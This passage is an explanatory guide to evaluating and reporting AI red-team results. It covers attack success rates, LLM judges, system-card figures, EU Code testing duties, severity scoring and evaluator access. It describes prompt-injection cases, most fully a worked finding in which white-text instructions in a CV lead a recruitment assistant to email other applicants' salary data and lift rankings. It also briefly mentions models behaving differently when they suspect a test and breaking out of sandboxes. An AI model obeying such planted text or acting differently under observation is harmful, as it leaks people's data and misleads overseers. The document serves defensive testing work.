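More specific instructions didn't reliably make attacks more successful. On GLM-5.2, the largest model in the test, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions simply asked for physical harm, but about 5% when they were more specific. The researchers suggest that explicitly mentioning a severe harm triggers refusals. For psychological harm, though, the most specific instructions worked best.

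The finding about examples is weaker than it appears in the table. The researchers compared source texts that already had examples with texts that didn't, rather than adding or removing examples themselves. There were only five source texts, so some other difference between them could explain the gap. The researchers did control the level of detail, and its overall effect was small. Feffer and colleagues also estimate that changing the type of harm shifts the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. But the type of harm is arguably part of what a team decides to test, and not just a matter of wording.

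The attackers were also AI models, so human testers may respond differently. But the main patterns held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model as attacker and as target. It seems safe to conclude that instructions matter, though the specific percentages seem less reliable.

Feffer and colleagues say a success rate can't be interpreted without the instructions the testers were given. This is a little strong, since a 90% rate would be alarming whatever the testers had been told, but it is fair for low rates. If the small company asked its testers only to extract applicants' data from the assistant, their report is no evidence that the ranking is safe. Where the exact instructions could help real attackers, the researchers recommend describing their main features instead, such as their length, their examples and the harms they name.

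### When a language model is the judge

In the framing experiment, a single language model judged all 20,812 responses because there were too many for people to read. Most large tests use a similar method, but judging models make mistakes. Nasr and colleagues warn that an attack can fool the judging model as well as the target, so they checked their successful attacks by hand.

Small error rates matter a lot when successes are rare. Suppose the judge in the test of the recruitment assistant wrongly labels 2% of failed attacks as successes. If all 400 attacks had failed, it would still label about eight as successes. Most of the 12 reported successes could then be false alarms, so it was worth having a person read all 12, which took perhaps an hour.

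Missed successes take more work to find. The same person read 100 of the 388 supposed failures and found no successes, but at the usual 95% confidence level the other 288 could still include up to about nine. That would make 21 successes in 400 attempts, or more than 5%. For some goals, the testers don't need a judging model. They can give each invented applicant a unique reference number and search the outgoing e-mails for it, although that search misses a leak in which the assistant describes someone's file in its own words.

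Well-known benchmarks can have grading errors too. According to *Gray Swan*, a set of notes on the security firm of that name, the firm and Anthropic found and corrected such errors in a prompt-injection benchmark before Anthropic published its results for one model. Such corrections can change a score even when the model stays the same, so a report should give the versions of both the judge and the tool.

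### Reading one system card

Readers can practise interpreting attack success rates with Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, so the numbers no longer describe its best defences.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces a passage on attacks through material that the model reads. Against Opus 5, an attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. For the earlier Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. The number of attempts belongs next to every percentage, because a rival could otherwise use accurate figures to make its model appear more resistant, by comparing its own single-attempt rate with Anthropic's 15-attempt rate.

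The passage also gives attack success rates within 15 attempts for other companies' models, which were 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers might distrust a comparison in which the publisher's own model ranks first, but Gray Swan, which developed the benchmark, now publishes its own tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in December 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, at 2.3% within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. The worst result was 94.3%, for an open model from Nvidia. The small company's choice of model may therefore matter more than any filter it could write.

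The card also gives a figure for browser agents, which visit web pages and click on things for the user. The Decoder reports an attack success rate of zero across 129 scenarios. By the statistical rule of three, which divides three by the number of scenarios, up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios, or one in 43, could still be vulnerable. The result is very good, and much better than those of earlier models, but it doesn't show that the agents are immune to attack.

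The card for Opus 4.8 shows the effect of safeguards more clearly. VentureBeat reports that when the model worked as a programming assistant, an adaptive attack program succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, and on 2.09% with additional safeguards. The small company should find out which of those safeguards come with the access it buys. This question comes up often because developers sell the same model with different protections. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms, and only Fable has extra restrictions for biology and cybersecurity.

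The kind of tool can matter even more. In the older test of Opus 4.6 described above, 78.6% of attackers succeeded when the model used a graphical interface, but all 200 attempts failed in a restricted programming environment. None of these environments resembles the recruitment assistant, so it still needs its own test.

One model can have several valid failure rates for prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed about 0.05% of the time when the attack came directly from the user and 3.77% when it was hidden in material the model read. Anthropic's card gives a third rate for the same model, 20.0%. This rate is the most relevant to the recruitment assistant, because its main exposure is to hidden instructions from applicants who can make several attempts.

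### Tests of rigour in the Code

Providers of the most capable models also promise to meet a testing standard if they sign the EU's voluntary code. Appendix 3.1 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires their tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These requirements don't apply to the small company, but the definitions are useful to anyone who runs a test.

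Internal validity means that the result is as accurate as possible within the test. The Code's suggestions include large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions and a close look at what the model did. Test material must also stay out of the training data, or the model may pass from memory. For its browser tests of Opus 4.8, Anthropic used web environments that it had kept out of training, according to VentureBeat.

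External validity means that the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. Here the small company would have to admit that its invented applicants all have tidy, two-page CVs in English. Developers of the strongest models also have to consider that a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

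A test is reproducible if the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. A language model's results can vary between runs and still be consistent, so nine successes in a second run of 400 wouldn't contradict the original 12. Providers can show reproducibility by having outsiders repeat the test, or by securely giving the AI Office the data, code and methods.

Realistic tests can be hard to reproduce because the live web changes every day. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes how the company tried to solve this by building thousands of imitation websites to test the AI agent in its Chrome browser. When the agent visits a site's real address, a program between the browser and the internet supplies the imitation. Every run starts from the same state, and the agent sees no odd address that might reveal the test. The small company could copy the idea cheaply with a mail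 server that accepts messages to any address and delivers none.

Appendix 3.2 sets a minimum effort for testers. They must at least match the ability of the people likely to misuse the model in the risk scenario under study, and they must give the model tools like those it will have in real products. They must also reduce the risk that the model hides what it can do. If the scenario involves professional criminals with their own software, two interns typing questions into a chat window for a week would not meet this standard.

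The Code does not specify how skilled the testers must be. For people who misuse a model, Appendix 3.2 refers only to the relevant scenario, so each provider has to make and defend its own estimate. The Code is more specific about outsiders who might try to steal a model, describing roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this appendix with what eight developers disclose. It lists the practice of giving the model five tries at each question and counting the question as solved if any answer is correct, which resembles reporting attack success within 15 attempts.

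Under Appendix 3.3, the more a provider relies on a safeguard when deciding that a risk is acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard, including under attack. It must consider whether the safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has bypassed it and whether it is likely to become less effective. The testing techniques must be at least state of the art. After *The Attacker Moves Second*, a provider would struggle to argue that a fixed list of old jailbreaks meets that standard.

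These duties concern systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks, so a provider can follow all three appendices without testing for a manipulated shortlist.

### STREAM and the quality of the report

A report on a rigorous test can still be useless. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote a reporting standard for tests of whether a model has dangerous chemical or biological knowledge. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and other organisations. The standard has 28 questions, some of them alternatives, which developers can use as a checklist and outsiders can use to grade reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used the standard to grade three model reports that predate it.

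Many of the questions cover the same details as the record for the recruitment assistant. A report should give the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the result. If a language model did the grading, the report should describe it and say whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other grading models. The safeguards matter because, as McCaslin and colleagues explain, a developer that tests the model only with its safeguards on makes it look less dangerous than it will be once someone finds a jailbreak.

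STREAM also covers details that security testers often leave out: what result would have shown that the model has, or lacks, the dangerous ability; an example test item with the model's answer; any notable disagreement about what the results mean; and how much time was available to study them before release. The small company could cover all of these in a page. If it had planned to launch at any attack success rate below 5%, for instance, its customers would want to know that and whether one of the testers had objected.

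The standard needs additions before it suits a red-team report. It is designed for benchmarks, which put a fixed set of questions to a model, so its summary checklist has no entry for the instructions given to human attackers or for whether those attackers adapted to the defence. It also covers only the quality of the reporting, as McCaslin and colleagues say, so a company could describe a weak test perfectly and get full marks. An expert reader could at least see that the test was weak, which most published success rates don't make possible.

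## Writing up findings, severity, fixes and the risk that remains

A finding is a record of one weakness, with its evidence, severity and status. The test of the recruitment assistant produced 12 leaks. Suppose all 12 came from CVs with instructions in white text, and the instructions worked because nothing checked whose files the assistant could search while it answered an applicant. One change to the code would stop all the leaks, so the testers should report them as a single finding rather than 12.

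### A complete entry

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | RA-2026-07: assistant e-mails other applicants' data to an outsider |
| Found | 14 October 2026, during the outside test |
| Affected version | 3.1, with the model version dated 1 September 2026. Earlier versions contain the same code |
| Attack path | An applicant uploads a PDF with an instruction in white text. The assistant converts it to plain text and gives it to the model. The model searches other applicants' files and copies salary histories into the acknowledgement, which the mail server sends without approval |
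| Evidence | The 12 CVs, the 12 e-mails and the logs of the database searches |
| Conditions | Default settings, no filter for invisible text. The attack succeeded with 12 of 400 CVs, all among the 50 that used white text |
| Impact | Confirmed: each e-mail disclosed one to three salary histories. Possible: by repeating the attack, an outsider could collect many of the 4,000 files |
| Severity | High, CVSS-B 8.2 (CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:P/PR:N/UI:N/VC:H/VI:N/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N). Anyone can apply for a job, no recruiter has to do anything, and nobody can recall leaked data |
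| Owner | The engineer in charge of the applicant database |
| Fix | Until the update: switch off automatic acknowledgements. Version 3.2 (9 November 2026): while the assistant answers an applicant, the database releases only that applicant's file. The converter also removes invisible text |
| Retest | 16 to 18 November 2026, version 3.2, same model version, 300 CVs: no leaks. In seven runs the model still requested other people's files, and the database refused |
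| Status | Leak repaired in 3.2. The model still sometimes obeys text in CVs; RA-2026-08 covers the effect on rankings |

The identifier stays the same even if someone rewords the title, so customers, engineers and any later advisory can refer to the same flaw.

The conditions let someone else repeat the attack. A CV that worked once may fail on the next run, so a single run without a leak doesn't show that the flaw is gone.

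The impact field separates what happened from what could happen, because testers are tempted to report the worst outcome they can imagine. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification used to score the entry, analysts should count only outcomes they are confident an attacker can achieve.

The owner is the person who can change the faulty part. If the weakness is in the model, the small company can't assign the fix to an engineer at the large developer, so it needs an employee who reports the problem to the developer and keeps asking about it.

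A retest also has to be large enough. At the original leak rate of 3%, a retest with 20 CVs would have shown no leaks 54% of the time even without a fix. The actual retest used 300 CVs, which reduces that chance to about one in 9,000, though the true leak rate could still be as high as about 1%. The 300 consisted of the 50 white-text CVs from October and 250 new ones written by testers who knew about the fix.

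### How severity scores work

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the American non-profit FIRST maintains, rates a flaw from 0 to 10. An analyst picks a value for each of a fixed set of metrics, and a formula converts these values into the score. Some metrics describe the attack. In the finding above, the attacker works over the internet, has no built-in protection to defeat, and needs no account and no action from anyone else. Other metrics describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the vulnerable system and in systems beyond it. Here the damage is severe but limited to confidentiality. The score is 8.2, which is in the High band (7.0 to 8.9).

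The B in "CVSS-B" means that the score uses only the base metrics, which assume a reasonable worst case. Employers can adjust the score to their own setup, and an employer that approves every acknowledgement by hand would get a lower one. The long code in the entry lists the analyst's choices. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to include this code, so readers can see which choice they disagree with. The score doesn't cover the number of customers affected, financial losses or legal duties. The *Vulnerability Metrics* page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database warns that CVSS is "not a measure of risk".

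CVSS suits ordinary software bugs, which usually work every time once an attacker knows how to trigger them, but it barely reflects how often a less reliable attack succeeds. The white-text attack worked with only 12 of 50 CVs, depending on the wording. The Attack Complexity metric expressly excludes the number of attempts an attacker needs. Attack Requirements does allow for attacks that succeed only occasionally, but its only values are None and Present. The testers chose Present; None would have raised the score from 8.2 to 8.7. With either value, an attack that worked 3% of the time would get the same score as one that worked 60% of the time.

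Even the choice between the two values is debatable. CVSS assumes that the attacker knows the flaw perfectly, and such an attacker would use the best wording. If that wording works nearly every time, the better value is None.

One could argue that CVSS measures how bad a successful attack would be, and that frequency belongs in a separate estimate of risk. This is reasonable as long as readers get both numbers, so the entry includes the success rate under the stated conditions.

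There is some evidence that severity scores also fail to distinguish between AI attacks. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) scored 56 attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types, using CVSS and three other schemes. The scores varied little between attacks, although schemes with more general factors separated them better. They conclude that many of the factors don't suit these attacks. But they averaged ratings from three language models, which tends to flatten differences, and some of the attacks may be about equally severe.

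*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) identifies a more specific problem in CVSS 3.1, an older version that many companies still use. That version has no direct way to represent attacks that run up a model's costs or trap an agent in a loop. Analysts have to approximate, so different attacks end up with similar scores. Version 4.0, which the entry uses, suits these systems better.

### What a scheme for AI agents adds

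OWASP's AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents, starts from the CVSS 4.0 score and adds points for what the affected agent can do. Version 0.8 is dated 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

An assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors. The recruitment assistant might get 1 each for acting without approval, taking instructions in ordinary language and behaving unpredictably. It might get 0.5 each for its tools, its use of context, its incomplete logs and its short-term memory. It gets 0 for changing identities, working with other agents and modifying itself. The total is 5 out of 10, and the calculation is:

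1. The gap between the CVSS score and the maximum is 10 − 8.2 = 1.8.
2. The added risk is 1.8 × 5/10 × 0.97 = 0.87. The 0.97 applies when someone has demonstrated an attack but nobody is known to be using it.
3. The sum is 8.2 + 0.87 = 9.07, which rounds to 9.1, or Critical.
4. The assessor multiplies the unrounded sum by 1.0 if protection is weak or absent, 0.83 if it is partial and 0.67 if it is strong and tested. With strong protection, the assistant's score would fall to 6.1, or Medium.

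The result depends on small judgements. If the assessor had scored any two factors half a point lower, the unprotected assistant would have been rated 8.9, or High. OWASP tells users to compare severity bands rather than decimals, and never to average scores across findings.

AIVSS is most useful for flaws that look minor in isolation. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant until its answers become inaccurate. This scores 2.1 under CVSS, because little data leaks and nothing crashes, but 7.1 under AIVSS. OWASP advises that in such cases restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory will help more than patching the flaw. A manipulated shortlist is a similar problem, because the wrong person gets the interview even though the program keeps running normally.

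But AIVSS has no input for a measured success rate either. Unpredictability raises the score, so an agent that falls for an attack occasionally can score higher than an otherwise identical one that falls for it every time. The limit on how much protections can lower the score is also questionable. OWASP calls it provisional and justifies it by agents' unpredictability. That makes sense for prompt injection, but once engineers add a missing permission check, that finding should come off the list altogether.

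### What "fixed" can mean

IBM's *What is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?* defines mitigation as making a flaw harder to exploit while reducing the potential damage. For AI tools, it helps to treat these two effects separately because they need different evidence.

| Response | Example in the assistant | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the flaw | The database releases only the applicant's own file | A review of the code, and a retest |
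| Lower the success rate | The converter removes invisible text | A retest by attackers who know about the filter |
| Limit the damage | A recruiter approves every outgoing e-mail | A test that assumes the model has already obeyed the attacker |
| Accept the risk | A CV can still influence its own ranking | A signed statement with reasons |

Whether version 3.2 "fixed" the finding depends on the finding's title. The current title describes e-mailing other applicants' data, which the database check fixed. If the title were "assistant obeys instructions in CVs", "fixed" would be false, because the model still obeyed them in seven of the 300 runs. The database check only limits the damage from prompt injection in general.

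No known method reliably stops a model from following instructions in text it should only read. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026), Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security blames the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in the model's input, where nothing reliably gives one part authority over another. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never disappear completely and compares it to scams, according to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*. In Constantin's *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (2026), Deliverance AI's chief executive says no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection. Security firms profit from this message and AI developers benefit from lower expectations, but the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues support the claim that the problem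 is unsolved.

Developers can still fix much of the system around the model. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* describes CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design in which the model only proposes actions and a separate program with fixed rules decides whether to carry them out. The August 2026 article found no version ready for commercial use. The small company's database check applies the same principle to a single action.

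Measures that limit damage can fail too. Fogel describes attacks in which a list of permitted commands helped the attacker, because the agent already had approval for everything the attack needed. The acknowledgement e-mail in version 3.1 gave attackers a similar channel, since it was harmless in normal use and went out without anyone approving it.

In its release notes, the small company could truthfully write: "Version 3.2 stops the assistant from sending other applicants' files in acknowledgements. Testers found no leaks in 300 attempts." It could not truthfully claim that the version "protects against prompt injection". If it had added only the text filter, it should write "reduced" instead of "stops" and give the attack success rates before and after the change, the number of attempts and what the attackers knew.

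### Findings written by software

Writing entries like this one takes time, and some vendors now offer software that does part of the work. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes one such platform. All three authors work for Dreadnode, which makes the platform, and their main evidence is their own case study.

The operator types a goal in ordinary language. An AI agent chooses from more than 45 kinds of attack, then writes and runs the test program. A language model scores each reply from 0 to 1 by how fully the target complied. The platform then reports each finding with its severity, the score, the best attack prompt, the target's reply, details of the method, compliance tags and a link to the full conversation.

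In the case study, the platform tested Meta's Llama Scout model on 68 harmful goals. It carried out 674 attacks in about three hours, and the operator wrote no code. At that speed, even a small company could run a test after every update. The links from each finding to the exchange behind it are just as valuable, because they let readers check any finding they doubt.

The paper's headline number shows why readers need to check, because it probably counts 152 refusals as successes. The paper gives an attack success rate of 85%, but also counts 401 full jailbreaks (59.5%), 20 partial ones and 253 refusals, for a total of 674 results. It doesn't explain the difference. The platform recorded 573 findings, which is 85% of 674, and rated 152 of them Low. The other 421 were rated Medium or higher, and that matches the number of full and partial jailbreaks combined. The Low findings were therefore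 probably refusals that still scored at least 0.3.

The severity ratings need checking as well. They combine the score with the type of goal, so extracting personal data is Critical at 0.9 or above whether the data belongs to one invented applicant or 4,000 real ones. In the case study, the same model wrote the attacks and judged the replies. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges can exaggerate severity, and the platform lets people correct a rating and record their reasons. The platform's findings don't include an owner, a fix or a retest, so somebody has to add those.

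The compliance tags are the riskiest part. The platform assigns them automatically, based on the type of goal and attack, and the paper calls them "compliance-ready evidence". The tags refer to OWASP's lists, MITRE ATLAS, a NIST risk framework and a Google security framework. None of these is EU law, and a tag only shows which catalogue entry the attack resembles.

One finding in the case study was a job advertisement with gendered language. The study's tags cover prompt injection, jailbreaks, manipulated input and risk measurement, but not discrimination. To judge whether an employer had broken the law, a lawyer would need to know whether it published the advertisement, what the text said and which country's rules applied. A manager who sees five framework names beside the finding could easily assume that someone had already checked whether it broke the law. A finding without tags can also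 describe a breach of the law. The small company could keep the tags under the heading "related catalogue entries" and have a named person write any legal assessment separately.

### The residual-risk statement

After the fixes, someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Act has its own test for high-risk systems, but any developer can record the decision. For version 3.2, the small company might write:

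> Text in a CV can still influence the ranking. In November 2026, 6 of 200 manipulated CVs rose by at least five places, compared with the same CVs without the added text. Other applicants for the same job may lose an interview as a result, and will probably never find out why. The company accepts the risk for now because the assistant can't rank CVs without reading them, and because recruiters see a warning beside any CV that contained invisible text. They get no warning about manipulation in visible text. The company considered ranking only from a fixed form, but employers would have had to ask every applicant to fill it in. The managing director accepted the risk on 27 November 2026, after hearing from the lead engineer and the data protection officer. The company will reconsider by 31 May 2027, and sooner if it changes the model or the assistant's permissions, if someone publishes a working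 attack on the ranking, or if more than 5% of manipulated CVs succeed in a monthly test.

Companies are most likely to leave out who bears the risk. "Residual risk: low" could mean a low risk to the company, while the applicants who might lose a job had no say in whether to accept the risk. Stating who bears the risk also makes it harder to justify accepting it just because a better fix would delay the release.

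The reasons should include at least one alternative and why the company rejected it. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether the company considered its options or ran out of time.

OWASP recommends that someone at the appropriate level of the organisation explicitly accept elevated risks. It proposes a board that includes the heads of security, legal affairs and privacy. Some small companies have too few staff for such a board, but they can at least make sure that the person who accepts a risk isn't the engineer who built the fix and has the authority to delay a release.

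OWASP's reasons for a new assessment include changes to models, tools or memory, new kinds of attack, and regular review dates. OWASP also warns that parts that seem safe separately can be dangerous together. For example, the company accepted the ranking risk because it assumed a recruiter would see the warning first. It should reopen that decision if an employer uses the setting for automatic rejections, even though the success rate hasn't changed.

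## Who did the testing, and with what access

Readers need to know who the testers were, what they could see and who could change their report. The managing director accepted the ranking risk after a test in which 6 of 200 manipulated CVs succeeded. That result would deserve less trust if the testers had built the ranking or worked for a firm that feared losing the contract for reporting bad results.

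### A statement about the testers

For the October test of the recruitment assistant, the report could include this:

> Two employees of an outside security firm tested version 3.1 for ten working days. The company chose the firm and paid it €22,000 regardless of the result. It also pays the firm about €15,000 a year to check its servers. One tester has examined web applications for eight years, and the other has attacked language-model tools since 2024. Neither has worked in recruitment. They had the source code, the system prompt and a copy of the assistant loaded with invented applicants, but could reach the model only through the large developer's public interface. The company read a draft, corrected two factual errors and asked the firm to remove the wording of one attack, which it did. The company could not change severity ratings or block publication.

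A marketing department would most like to cut the sentence about the servers. Outsiders can't tell whether the second contract led the firm to soften its report, but the contract gives the firm a reason to stay on good terms with its client.

Security firms usually take money from the companies they test, so a reader who rejected all such reports would have few left. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's own arrangements show how hard this standard is to meet. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, though Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and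 Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). An evaluator investing that much in a new line of business may hesitate to embarrass its first big client.

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund. No company would then pay its own tester directly, though the industry would still fund the testing. An unpaid tester can also depend on the company it assesses. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment for its current assessment of OpenAI, but it hopes to return in early 2027 with broader access, and OpenAI decides how much access it gets.

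The testers' skills determine what they can recognise. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent by CAISI, a US government centre whose team knew both conventional cybersecurity and the security of AI agents. The team found two new flaws and at first thought attackers couldn't use them because of other protections. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, which worked about half the time and could let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. A team of ordinary software testers might well have dismissed both flaws as harmless. The recruitment assistant's testers can recognise a leaked salary, but might not notice that a manipulated ranking pushes down applicants who took a career break.

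### What each level of access can reveal

In 2025 most outside evaluators of leading models could do little more than send the model questions and read its answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time, which companies tend to lump together as "access". The paper calls access to the model black-box if testers see only inputs and outputs, grey-box if they see some of the model's internal workings, and white-box if they see all of them and can retrain it.

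| Access | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Attacks that work for any customer | Abilities that the safeguards conceal; anything before release |
| Black-box, before release, with safeguards switched off | Dangerous abilities behind the safeguards, and sometimes the model's written reasoning | Behaviour that none of the testers' prompts happens to trigger |
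| Grey-box, such as the probability the model gave each word | Near misses, where the model almost obeyed an attacker | Behaviour that appears only after retraining |
| White-box, including the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | Abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out | What the company knew and how it decided |
| Internal documents and staff | Gaps between public claims and internal evidence | Flaws that nobody in the company has noticed |

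A vendor can give testers only the access it has itself. The small company can open its own code to the testers, but not the internals of the large developer's model, so the October test was white-box for the code and black-box for the model. This was enough to find RA-2026-07, because anyone reading the code could spot the missing permission check. Testers with only the upload form would have had to find it by chance, and 350 of the 400 CVs would not have revealed it. Access to the weights might help explain why the model follows instructions in white text, but the small company can't change that behaviour.

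Access to internal documents can matter more than any test, because documents can contain information that prompting a model would not reveal. In the public version of an August 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a factor just below two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

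Brinsa complains that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence. Readers who can't check the figures still have to trust someone, though trusting METR is an improvement on trusting Anthropic. An evaluator can at least show where its conclusions depend on private material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic report, lists what the reviewers saw: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tries to mark each conclusion that relies on non-public evidence.

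### What the Code asks of signatories

Appendix 3.4 of the Code covers all of a signatory's evaluation teams, including in-house ones. Teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are evaluating. Under the Code, indications of this expertise include a doctorate or recognised publications, having designed a published or widely used test for that risk, and three years of relevant work. Equivalent experience also counts. Teams should also get enough information, computing power, engineering help and time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most risks and methods.

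Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The Code gives twenty days as an example, not a fixed minimum, so a shorter test isn't automatically a breach. But a signatory that allowed five days would need a good explanation of what the testers could still do properly in that time.

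Appendix 3.5 requires independent outside evaluators in addition to the provider's own tests, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. The second applies if the provider searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A provider could abuse the second exception by offering little access and demanding strict secrecy, which will attract fewer qualified applicants.

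To protect the model from theft, Appendix 4.5 calls for outside security reviews, at least where the provider's own staff lack the expertise. Under Measure 7.4, the provider includes any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers in its Model Report, and explains its choice of evaluators or justifies having none. The evaluators and reviewers keep control over the publication of their findings, but this is subject to existing confidentiality obligations, which the provider usually drafts. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report on one such contract, which can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If "confidential" is defined broadly enough, the developer has almost a veto over what the evaluator publishes.

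The Code repeatedly calls for "appropriate" measures, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these to three levels of access. Black-box access with minimal information would count as best practice, and might be enough for a minor update. Grey-box access with substantial information would be the state of the art, suitable for a model with much greater abilities than the last. White-box access with comprehensive information would be more innovative. They base the levels on existing literature and discussions with experts, and the Commission has not adopted them. The lowest level looks too low, since under Appendix 3.4 a team may need internal model data and the model versions with the fewest safeguards. A draft EU act on the Commission's own evaluations goes further and includes access to weights, which the Future of Life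 Institute (2026) supports because some risks don't show up in tests through an interface.

### The terms Anthropic and OpenAI announced

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

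NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes METR's terms of access at Anthropic. The most detailed accounts of the OpenAI arrangements come from the evaluators, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
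|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| What the company keeps back | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | What OpenAI finds technically infeasible, insecure or commercially sensitive to share | Anything beyond the agreed list, unless OpenAI approves a request |
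| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories, which METR can question in public | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo proves it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

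On paper, METR has the best terms of the three, but not everyone who works with Anthropic gets them. The company plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the first need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. A press release that mentions "independent evaluators" could refer to either arrangement. Even METR doesn't see the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks through evaluators who also work for other companies. For similar reasons, METR's team can't share its work with colleagues elsewhere in METR.

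The last restriction would stop Transluce from telling the public if its staff found deception in an internal model. They could still tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which gets the full report. Transluce also promises to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

The rule on staff conversations is harder to judge. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, if OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain what it couldn't conclude as a result. This keeps office rumours out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI a say over warnings that were never written down. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group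 Nightingale objects that assessors can speak freely only with approved employees and can't read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to talk to others and that no standards for such work exist yet.

Delaying publication can keep a finding from readers as effectively as redaction if nobody sets an end date. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants assessors to allow time for fixes before they publish. OpenAI's November protocols include disclosure periods. A delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use immediately. The small company took 26 days to get from the discovery of its database flaw to version 3.2, so a firm 30-day limit would have been enough. A finding that the company broke its own safety policy gives attackers nothing to exploit, so that reason for delay doesn't apply.

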